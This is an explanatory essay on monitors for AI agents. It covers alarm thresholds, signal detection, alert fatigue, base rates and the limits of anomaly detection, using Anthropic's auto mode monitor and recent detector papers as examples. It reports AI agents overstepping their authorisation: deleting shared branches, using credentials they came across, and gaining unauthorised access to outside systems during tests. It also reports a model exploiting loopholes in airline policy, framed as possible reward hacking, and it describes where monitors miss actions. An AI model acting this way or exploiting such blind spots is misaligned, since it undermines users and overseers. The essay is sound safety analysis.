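# Alert fatigue and alarm thresholds in monitors for AI agents that face new situations

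## How a monitor turns an agent's actions into alerts

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, or sending messages. Some of these actions can do damage, and nobody can watch all of them, so companies that run agents often add a monitor. The monitor reads an agent's actions or internal states and scores how suspicious each one is. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alert, which is a signal to block or review the action. The reviewer may be a person or a second AI model.

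A monitor that raises too few alerts lets harmful actions through, but too many alerts on harmless work use up reviewers' time. After a long run of pointless alerts, reviewers may also respond more slowly or less carefully to the next one, a problem called alert fatigue. The right threshold therefore depends on the people who handle the alerts as well as on the software.

### One action, from proposal to alert

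Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the monitor it built for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a similar incident inside the company.

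Most actions never reach that monitor. The agent can read files and search the code freely because doing so changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip the monitor, because the developer can inspect them afterwards. But if a command would delete branches, the monitor checks it before it runs.

The monitor reads the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's commentary, which might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action, or the tools' output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first filter decides whether to block the action. If it decides to block, a second pass reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and can clear the action. The branch deletion stays blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent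 then receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If no one is at the keyboard, the process ends.

This is now an ordinary way to run a coding agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

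Anthropic's monitor doesn't output a suspicion score that a person could look up. The threshold for its first filter is set by the wording of its instructions, which tell it to "err on the side of blocking". Research papers usually give the threshold as an explicit number. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on trusted monitors for untrusted agents, treats the monitor as a function M that takes the user's task x and some view T′ of the agent's run (the sequence of tool actions and their outputs) and returns a score s = M(x, T′). The run goes to a human supervisor only if s exceeds a threshold q, and the researchers set q so that no more than a chosen share of harmless runs will exceed it. This monitor scores a whole run, while Anthropic's judges one action at a time, but both use a threshold in the same way.

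Other designs put more automated steps between the score and the person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

An action is either acceptable or not, and the monitor either raises an alert or doesn't. That makes four outcomes.

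| | Acceptable action | Unacceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | False alarm | Correct alert, or hit |
| **No alert** | Correct silence | Miss |

The blocked branch deletion was a correct alert. If the agent runs the project's tests and the monitor raises no alert, that silence is also correct. A false alarm can occur when an agent copies a file to its own company's cloud storage. By default, Anthropic's monitor treats everything outside the current code repository as external, so the copy can look like a leak. Anthropic tells customers to list the storage and domains they trust so that the monitor stops blocking "routine internal operations".

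In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the monitor treats this as permission to overwrite the shared history, which the user never mentioned.

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that raise an alert. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that raise none. The two have different denominators, and neither is a share of alerts: a 1% false-alarm rate does not mean that 1% of alerts are false. (Since misconduct is rare, the real figure can be far higher.)

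Neither rate means much alone. In *Signal Detection Theory*, the psychologist Heeger describes a Boston commission that reviewed 10,000 medical cases and judged that doctors had handled 100 of them very badly. Patients had sued in only 20 of those 100. Critics of the profession concluded that patients sue too little, while the American Medical Association concluded that they sue too much. The figures can't settle the argument because they don't include the number of suits from the other 9,900 cases.

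### Where to draw the line

Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, is the standard way to reason about these errors. It applies wherever someone must distinguish two kinds of case using imperfect evidence. It assumes that each case yields a single number, here the suspicion score, and that the ranges for the two kinds overlap.

Say that acceptable actions score 0 on average and unacceptable ones score 2. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of each group fall within one point of its average. Now draw a threshold t. Every acceptable action that scores above t is a false alarm, and every unacceptable action that scores below t is a miss. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

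- false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- miss rate = Φ(t − 2)

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use the same pair of curves and work through a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 1 is halfway between the two averages, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are equal. A threshold of 2 is the average of the unacceptable group, so the monitor misses half of that group.

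Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.33, the last step in the table, spares the reviewers about 13 false alarms in every 1,000 acceptable actions but lets through another 13 of every 100 unacceptable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of action occurs and how serious each error is, which the two curves don't show.

No threshold eliminates both errors as long as the groups overlap, and with real agents they do. Anthropic tuned its monitor to honest mistakes and to what it calls overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent happened to find or deleting something in its way. Anthropic describes such actions as looking like "reasonable problem-solving" that goes beyond what the user authorised.

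### Sensitivity and criterion

Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups of scores lie. It is usually measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 2 in this example. The criterion is the monitor's threshold. Moving the criterion reduces one type of error but increases the other, while higher sensitivity can reduce both. If the averages were 3 standard deviations apart instead of 2, the monitor could keep its 1% false-alarm rate and miss 25% of unacceptable actions rather than 63%.

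In published tests, Anthropic ran the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions. The first filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the second pass, which uses reasoning, lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

That looks like a plain swap of one error for the other, but it probably isn't only that. Two error rates are enough to calculate d′, using the inverse of Φ:

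d′ = Φ⁻¹(1 − miss rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The result is roughly 2.9 for the first filter and 3.6 for the two stages together. So the reasoning pass seems to have sorted the actions better, and it moved the threshold about 0.9 standard deviations (measured from the midpoint between the groups) towards letting actions through. These numbers are rough because the sample is only 52 actions and the formula assumes bell curves of equal width, which Stanislaw and Todorov consider a particularly suspect assumption.

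Radiologists arrived at a similar two-stage arrangement decades ago. In 1949 the president of their North American society pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that this was partly because the radiologists had different criteria. The remedy was to have them review all the images with a low bar for suspicion, then review the suspicious ones again with a high bar.

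The distinction also helps in judging claims that a monitor has improved, because a lower miss rate alone doesn't prove improvement. While designing its monitor, Anthropic tried a version that read only the agent's tool calls and none of the user's messages. That version had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A later case is harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. More information ought to raise sensitivity, but Anthropic published no false-alarm rates with those figures, and a lower threshold could also have reduced misses without any gain in sensitivity.

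Human reviewers have a sensitivity and a criterion too. Heeger imagines two equally well trained doctors checking the same scan for a tumour. One thinks a missed tumour may be fatal, while a false alarm leads only to a routine biopsy, so that doctor readily reports a tumour. The other worries more about needless surgery and reports one less often. More training wouldn't remove this difference, since neither doctor lacks skill.

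The same ambiguity arises when a reviewer's performance drops. People who watch for rare targets tend to catch fewer of them over time, and researchers have often attributed this to failing attention. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the detection rate can fall either because sensitivity has dropped, which also increases false alarms, or because the criterion has moved up, which reduces them. In many experiments, false alarms are so rare from the start that they have no room to fall, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart.

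The right remedy depends on whether a person's sensitivity or criterion has changed. Factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their working day goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in criterion, and this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining instead. Similarly, someone who approves almost every alert late in the day may still be able to tell good actions from bad, but need much more evidence before saying no.

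Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, so a fair comparison of two monitors has to cover all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (1 minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very high to very low. A very high threshold flags nothing, which puts the curve at the bottom left corner, and a very low one flags everything, which puts it at the top right. Guesswork gives a straight diagonal between these corners, and the better the monitor, the further the curve bows towards the top left. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. This number equals the chance that a randomly chosen unacceptable action scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Although the area is high in the worked example, at 0.92, the monitor misses 63% of unacceptable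 actions when its operators hold the false-alarm rate to 1%. The area averages over every threshold, including many that would produce more alerts than reviewers could handle, so it can be a poor guide to how a monitor will perform at the few thresholds that are practical.

People most want agents for situations that nobody foresaw. Legitimate work looks least familiar in those situations, so its scores rise towards those of unacceptable actions. If the average score of acceptable actions in the example rose from 0 to 1, the threshold of 2.33 would raise false alarms on 9% of them instead of 1%, and it would still miss as many unacceptable actions as before.

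## New, unusual and unauthorised actions

A monitor that scores how unusual an action is can be triggered by any new kind of work, good or bad, while one that scores whether the user allowed the action need not be affected by newness, at least in principle. Writing about monitors often fails to distinguish these properties, so four words need separate definitions.

An action is novel if no action of its kind appears in the data the developers used to build the monitor or set its threshold. An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under the baseline, the record or statistical model of normal behaviour. An action is unauthorised if someone whose permission it needs, such as the user or the owner of the affected system, hasn't given it in words or by clear implication. An action is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off.

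Novel things aren't always anomalous. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) discuss an image model trained only on pictures of clothing that gives a higher probability to pictures of handwritten digits than to the clothing. They attribute this to small errors in the model's estimate of what is normal. A familiar action can also be anomalous, such as a backup script that runs at noon after running at 2 a.m. every night for a year.

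Unauthorised actions can be harmless. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. If it guessed right, the deletion would have done what the user wanted. But the user had never identified that job, and it could have been a colleague's. Authorised actions can also do harm, as when a user orders a database migration that turns out to destroy customer records.

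Behaviour alone can't settle whether something is authorised. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that employees run on company computers without approval, shows this with a "behavioural twin". An agent and an ordinary program run the same script, with the same shell and the same pattern of network connections, and only the remote service they contact differs. A detector that ignores the identity of that service has to flag both or neither. The paper concludes that authorisation depends on identity and policy, which seems right. It also argues that an agent's actions are by construction the ones its user asked for, but this goes too far, because nobody asked the agent to delete that particular job.

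What reviewers need to hear about is unauthorised or harmful actions. Novelty and anomaly are useful only as clues to those.

### Denning's argument

The classic case for treating the unusual as a clue is *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Denning proposed a system that would read a computer's audit records (who logged in, which programs they ran, which files they opened) and compare each person's activity with a profile of that person's past. The reasoning runs as follows:

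1. Misuse looks abnormal. An intruder with a stolen password may log in at odd hours or from an odd place, and run programs that the account's owner never runs.
2. Normal behaviour is stable enough to model, so a profile built from past records will fit most of a person's legitimate work in future.
3. Therefore abnormal behaviour deserves suspicion.

The conclusion needs both premises. Even if all misuse looks abnormal, most abnormal behaviour could still be innocent. Stability rules this out by keeping abnormal but legitimate behaviour rare.

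In one of Denning's statistical models, the system records a quantity, computes its mean and standard deviation, and reports any new value more than d standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/d² of values fall that far out. With d = 4, that is at most 1 in 16.

Suppose an agent changes 12 files per task on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A task that changes more than 28 files then raises an alert, which should happen for at most 1 task in 16. If the user asks the agent to rename a function that appears in 300 files, the count is 72 standard deviations above the mean, even though the agent is doing exactly what the user asked. The inequality doesn't cover this task because it applies only to values drawn from the same distribution as the old ones.

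Denning knew that people change jobs, learn new skills and mistype commands, and that software updates also alter behaviour. For an office worker in the 1980s, such changes interrupted a routine. An agent meant for unforeseen situations has no comparable routine, because people use it for problems that differ from earlier ones. The assumption that behaviour is stable therefore fails for such an agent, though it can still hold for one that processes the same kind of invoice every night. More data would reduce the number of surprises but not eliminate them. Even a good baseline can go out of date, which is a separate problem.

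The premise that misuse looks abnormal is also weaker for AI agents. It made sense for break-ins because an intruder has different habits and aims from the account's owner. An overeager agent has the same habits as a well-behaved one and is trying to finish the same task. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, is closer to Denning's intruder because the agent starts pursuing someone else's aim. Unusual behaviour may therefore be a better sign of prompt injection than of overeagerness.

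### Why anomaly detection disappointed in networks

Researchers have long tested Denning's idea on computer networks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions after years of academic work on it. Most systems in use still looked for the signatures of known attacks.

Part of Sommer and Paxson's answer is that machine learning excels at recognising things that resemble earlier examples. An anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic only, so it must treat anything that doesn't resemble them as an attack. That is safe in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal, but network traffic is not a closed world. Sommer and Paxson stressed how much ordinary traffic varies, even in basic properties such as the volume of data and the length of connections.

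Errors also did more harm than in book recommendation, where a wrong suggestion loses the shop little. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a miss can do serious damage. Good test data was scarce because real traffic is private. Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap. A detector could flag unusual traffic, but the analyst needed to know whether it broke the organisation's rules, and traffic allowed at a university might be forbidden at a bank.

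Agents probably make the problem of variety worse, since one agent may debug a program in the morning and negotiate a refund in the afternoon. But a monitor built on a language model is better placed to deal with the semantic gap, because it can read the user's request and the company's policy. A network detector in 2010 had no access to a statement of what anyone wanted. Sommer and Paxson advised developers to keep a detector's scope narrow and to identify the threat it was meant to find. Their advice also applies well to agent monitors, and there is a mathematical reason for it.

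### No detector covers everything new

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that no test for such inputs can beat chance against every possible alternative, even if the test uses a perfect model of normal behaviour.

Suppose an agent's normal actions are 40% file edits, 40% test runs, 10% pushes (uploads of a branch to the shared server) and 10% deletions of a branch there. The monitor scores each action by how rare it is in this normal mix, so pushes and deletions get the same score. A fault then makes the agent delete a branch every time it should push one, and deletions rise to 20% of its actions. The monitor still produces 80% low scores and 20% high scores. Whatever the threshold, it flags the faulty agent's actions just as often as it flagged the normal ones.

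A score that singled out deletions would do better here and worse against some other change. By the theorem, any score that can give different inputs the same value has such blind spots. The theorem covers judgements about one input at a time, so a monitor that counted deletions over a whole week would avoid this particular problem. The theorem rules out a general-purpose detector of the unfamiliar that needs no assumptions about which unfamiliar things matter.

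Later work on learning from data partly qualifies this. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proved that no learning method can guarantee good detection if unfamiliar inputs may come from anywhere, particularly where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) showed that detection is often possible in a weaker sense, in which the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution. That may explain why detectors often work in practice.

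The choice of measure causes problems in experiments too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never had to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they then showed it dogs, a standard measure of distance from the training data separated them from the familiar images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than chance.

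In larger image models, Li and colleagues found that measuring distance along only the most relevant features raised the area under the curve by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those features, and the best features for one set of images made detection worse on others. The numbers don't transfer to agents because the experiments used images, but agent monitors have the same difficulty, since someone has to decide which differences count before distance is a meaningful measure.

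### Four cases

Crossing familiarity with authorisation gives four cases.

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Running the project's tests | Deleting shared branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches" |
| **New** | Upgrading an airline ticket so that the flight can change | Uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster |

A monitor that flags unusual actions should handle the test run and the token upload correctly, but it is likely to get the other two wrong.

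The branch deletion, which also comes from Anthropic's log, looks like routine cleanup. Developers often list branches, match names against a pattern and delete the ones they no longer need. A baseline of ordinary coding would contain many such commands, some identical to this one. The deletion was a problem because it did not match the request.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes a test from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays a customer-service agent. A customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids. But the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights, so the model proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated the solution, which Anthropic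 called insightful and legitimate.

The same announcement acknowledges that clever ways around a constraint could elsewhere count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives. Anthropic's system card for the model, a longer technical report, is even less approving and describes the upgrade as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The model had found another loophole, cancelling the booking and making a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". Sometimes its reasoning mentioned the customer's distress, for instance after a death in the family.

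So the upgrade is authorised only if the policy's wording matters more than its purpose; otherwise, the benchmark was right to treat a refusal as the correct response. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification. An airline could instead add a sentence permitting upgrades that make a modification possible. The actions would then be clearly authorised but just as new, so a monitor that measured only novelty would give them the same score under either policy.

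### Three kinds of monitor

Some monitors measure how far an action is from a baseline of normal behaviour, some look for known bad patterns, and some judge whether the user authorised the action.

| What the monitor checks | New and authorised | Familiar and unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a baseline | Probable false alarm | Probable miss |
| Known bad patterns | No alert unless a pattern happens to match | Alert only if a pattern covers it |
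| Authorisation | No alert if the monitor reads the permission correctly | Alert if the monitor notices that permission is missing |

The one real advantage of measuring distance is that it might catch misconduct that nobody had imagined. A list of patterns can't do that, but it takes few resources to run and its alerts are easy to explain. It can still raise an alert on legitimate work that matches a pattern, which security analysts call a benign trigger. Judging authorisation is the only one of the three approaches that addresses both hard cases directly, but it requires the most understanding because the monitor has to interpret what people said and meant.

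Language models make that kind of judgement feasible. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) contrasts them with systems that check a structured record of an agent's run against predefined rules. Language models can recognise a broader range of suspicious behaviour, but they are slower, cost more and may raise more false alarms. If a language model reads every event, the cost also grows with the number of events. The paper therefore explores combining the two approaches.

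### Two detectors trained on agents' runs

Two 2026 papers with "anomaly" in their titles describe detectors that work quite differently. Neither detector has been properly tested on legitimate new behaviour.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small neural network that checks an agent's sequence of steps against its task. One part turns the task into a list of 128 numbers. Another turns the steps into a list of the same length, then tries to reconstruct the original steps from it. The network learns to place each task close to its own steps and far from those of other tasks, and to reconstruct the steps accurately. A sequence that doesn't fit its task, or that the network can't reconstruct, looks anomalous. Like Denning's method, this one measures distance from a baseline, but it is more sophisticated because it takes the task into account.

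Advani trained the network on 5,752 good runs from two public datasets. For testing, GPT-5 made bad runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones, such as closing the music app in the middle of a request for new releases. On this test, 94% of the detector's alerts were correct, and it caught 91% of the bad runs. These figures imply that it also raised alerts on roughly 5% or 6% of the good runs. It took 32 milliseconds per run, at least 17 times faster than the language models in the comparison.

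The detector also caught 86% of 3,802 bad runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures from systems with several agents. Neither collection contained good runs, so neither gives a false-alarm rate. All 1,000 good runs in the test came from the same two datasets as the training data. The results therefore show that the detector can recognise unfamiliar failures, but they don't show whether it would raise false alarms on unfamiliar good runs. Precision also fell on runs of more than ten steps, because the network reconstructs long valid sequences poorly, and work in unforeseen situations may well take many steps.

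In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to detect whether a run is abnormal and, if so, identify the first wrong step. The agent can then return to the point before the error instead of starting again. They built 63,484 training and test examples by pairing expert runs with damaged copies in which the agent failed the task, wasted steps, or carried on when it should have stopped. Since the model learns from labelled examples of particular faults, TrajAD is closer to a detector of known bad patterns than its name suggests.

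The specially trained model caught 82% of the bad runs with a precision of 83%. It identified both the faulty step and what was wrong with it in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the same model without the special training.

Liu and colleagues also ran something close to a novelty test. They trained a version on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. It scored 83.1% on a combined measure of precision and detection, against 83.8% for a version also trained on embodied tasks. The small gap is encouraging because even normal runs in the new domain were unfamiliar to the first version. But the measure combines false alarms with misses, and Liu and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate for the new domain.

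The definition of "normal" is also questionable. The good examples are all expert runs, and a run counts as anomalous if a shorter one would have achieved the same result. An agent exploring an unfamiliar system will often try things that turn out to be unnecessary, so a careful search that succeeds on the third attempt counts as a fault. Flagging such runs may be a sensible way to save computing time, but inefficiency is a poor reason to alert someone responsible for safety.

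### A monitor that judges permission

Anthropic instructs the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, the monitor should treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the fix.

Suppose an agent debugging a script tries to share it on GitHub Gist, a website for code snippets. The monitor checks the post because it goes to an outside service. A blanket permission from an earlier session can't exempt the command from this check, because auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

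The monitor first uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to determine what the command would do. If the agent had hidden the upload inside a script, the monitor would evaluate the script's contents. It treats a chain of commands as a single action.

It then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside sources without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Next, it checks a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Finally, it checks whether the user's words cover the action. Here they don't, and the script might be confidential, so the monitor blocks the post. If the user had explicitly asked to publish the script, the result would presumably have been different.

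The fast filter and the slower second pass both follow this procedure and differ only in their final instruction. The filter must answer yes or no immediately, while the second pass must reason carefully first. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 acceptable actions.

The 17% miss rate for the two stages together amounts to about 9 of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved the figure a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the uncertainty in a proportion, is

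(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 9 misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 9% to 30%.

That range accounts for chance but not for how the cases were found. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to detect. The false-alarm rate is precise for the everyday work of Anthropic's staff, but there is no separate figure for new kinds of task, where false alarms should be most common.

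Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the monitor misread the user's consent. Sometimes the request was vague, but in other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated this as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

A test on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data fits this diagnosis. The two stages missed only 5.7% of them, even though many were disguised. Sending passwords to an unknown server looks wrong whatever the user said earlier, so catching it depends less on judging correctly what the user agreed to.

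### When the user has authorised nothing specific

One objection is that the user can't have approved a specific action for a situation nobody foresaw. If any action the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised, the monitor still penalises novelty.

The objection has some force, especially for auto mode, because the monitor doesn't see the output of the agent's tools. In an unforeseen situation, that output often contains the justification for an action. For example, an agent might find an error log showing that the main server has failed and that only an unusual command will restore service. The monitor would see the command but not the log. Anthropic accepts this limitation, partly because the monitor performed worse on overeager actions when it could read tool outputs and the agent's own commentary.

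Still, a user can remove a penalty for lack of permission by giving permission, while neither the user nor the agent can make a rare action less rare. The user can give permission in advance and in general terms, for example by allowing any change to a test server that holds no real data. New actions within those limits are then authorised even though nobody predicted them. The danger is that broad permission makes it easier to read too much into the user's consent, the mistake that caused most of the misses.

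A refusal also needn't end the task. Anthropic reports that a blocked agent usually finds another route, so a false alarm typically leads to a single retry. The agent in the branch case could delete only the local branches, or list the shared ones and ask. The airline policy doesn't settle whether upgrading a ticket in order to change the flight is acceptable, so that agent could ask a supervisor.

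This reply is weakest when nobody is available to answer the agent's questions. An unattended agent that keeps running into blocks stops, which can do harm in an emergency. When somebody is available, each question takes some of their attention, so the strength of the reply also depends on how many questions they have to answer.

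## How many alerts are false and what they cost

How many questions reach a person depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate and on how much acceptable work the agent does. Whether those questions were worth asking also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are unacceptable. If unacceptable actions are rare enough, even a monitor with small error rates will raise mostly false alarms.

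### The base-rate argument

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this argument to systems that detect break-ins on computers. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

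Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. Let U mean that an action is unacceptable and A that the monitor raises an alert. Then:

P(U | A) = P(U) × P(A | U) / [P(U) × P(A | U) + P(not U) × P(A | not U)]

The left side is the precision, the share of alerts triggered by unacceptable actions. P(U) is the base rate, P(A | U) is the hit rate and P(A | not U) is the false-alarm rate. When unacceptable actions are rare, P(not U) is close to 1, so the false-alarm rate is multiplied by almost 1 while the hit rate is multiplied by the small base rate.

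Axelsson imagined an office with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches everything. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

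Several detectors that other researchers had tested by then had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this office, though the best came close to what it needed. Lincoln Labs ran the most ambitious of those tests for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks, but false alarms did not rise by a similar amount. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. The detectors were never tested on activity that was both new and harmless, and Advani's test of an agent monitor has the same gap.

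*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still counts the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue. It cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 1 in 10,000 of the daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

### A million agent actions

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode allow the same calculation for agents. Suppose agents take a million actions like those in Anthropic's tests, and 100 of them (1 in 10,000) are unacceptable. The full pipeline, a fast filter plus a reasoning pass, misses 17% of unacceptable actions and flags 0.4% of acceptable ones. It would produce 83 correct alerts and about 4,000 false ones, so about 2% of its alerts would be correct. The fast filter alone would produce about 93 correct alerts and 85,000 false ones, so about 0.1%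 would be correct.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common such actions are. Axelsson also assumed a rate, two intrusions a day, and called for measurements to replace it. The table shows the results if the true rate is ten times higher or lower.

| Base rate | Correct alerts per million actions, full pipeline | Precision, full pipeline | Precision, fast filter alone |
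|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in every row, at about 4,000 for the full pipeline and 85,000 for the filter, while the number of real cases among the alerts changes.

Uncertainty about the base rate affects precision far more than uncertainty about the miss rate. As the miss rate rises across its plausible range, from 9% to 30%, precision falls only from 2.2% to 1.7%. A monitor that missed nothing would reach only 2.4% at the same false-alarm rate. For half of its alerts to be correct, the full pipeline would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%, roughly a fiftieth of the present one.

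Real base rates are hard to find, but one large search gives some idea of how much they vary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of about 1 in 120 million across all 481 million transcripts.

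The initial scan searched for internet access, not misconduct, so its 9.2 million flags weren't false alarms in the usual sense. Lesser misconduct must also have been more common than these four incidents. Still, the base rate was about 2,500 times higher in the narrow pool than in the wide one, so a monitor with the same error rates would have had far better precision in the narrow pool. However, narrowing the search meant missing the fourth incident.

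A precision of 2% is too low for some purposes, but the alert has still raised the probability that the action is unacceptable from 0.01% to 2%, about 200 times. A 2% chance easily justifies a few minutes of someone's time if the action might erase a customer database, but not if it might overwrite a scratch file. When the monitor raises no alert, the probability falls to about 1 in 59,000. Axelsson found the absence of an alert similarly reassuring, mostly because intrusions are so rare.

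The cost of a review also depends on who does it. Having people read 85,000 alerts to find 93 real cases would be impractical, but auto mode passes the fast filter's alerts to a language model, which is much cheaper. Each step raises the share of unacceptable actions, from 1 in 10,000 before the filter to about 1 in 900 among the actions it flags and about 1 in 50 among those the reasoning pass also flags. A person who reviewed only these last alerts would have a much easier search, but would not see 17 of the original 100 unacceptable actions.

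### From one action to a whole task

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a task, and each one gives the monitor another opportunity for a false alarm. Let p be the false-alarm rate per action and n the number of acceptable actions in the task. If alerts are independent, the chance that all n actions pass without an alert is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

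With auto mode's rate of 0.4%, that comes to 33% over 100 actions.

Alerts may not be independent, however. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a paper on monitors that read a model's internal activations, gives the limits for that case. If each of a task's n actions has the same false-alert rate p, the rate for the whole task is between p and np, capped at 100%.

| Acceptable actions in the task | Lowest possible rate | Rate if alerts are independent | Highest possible rate |
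|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 18% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 33% | 40% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 87% | 100% |

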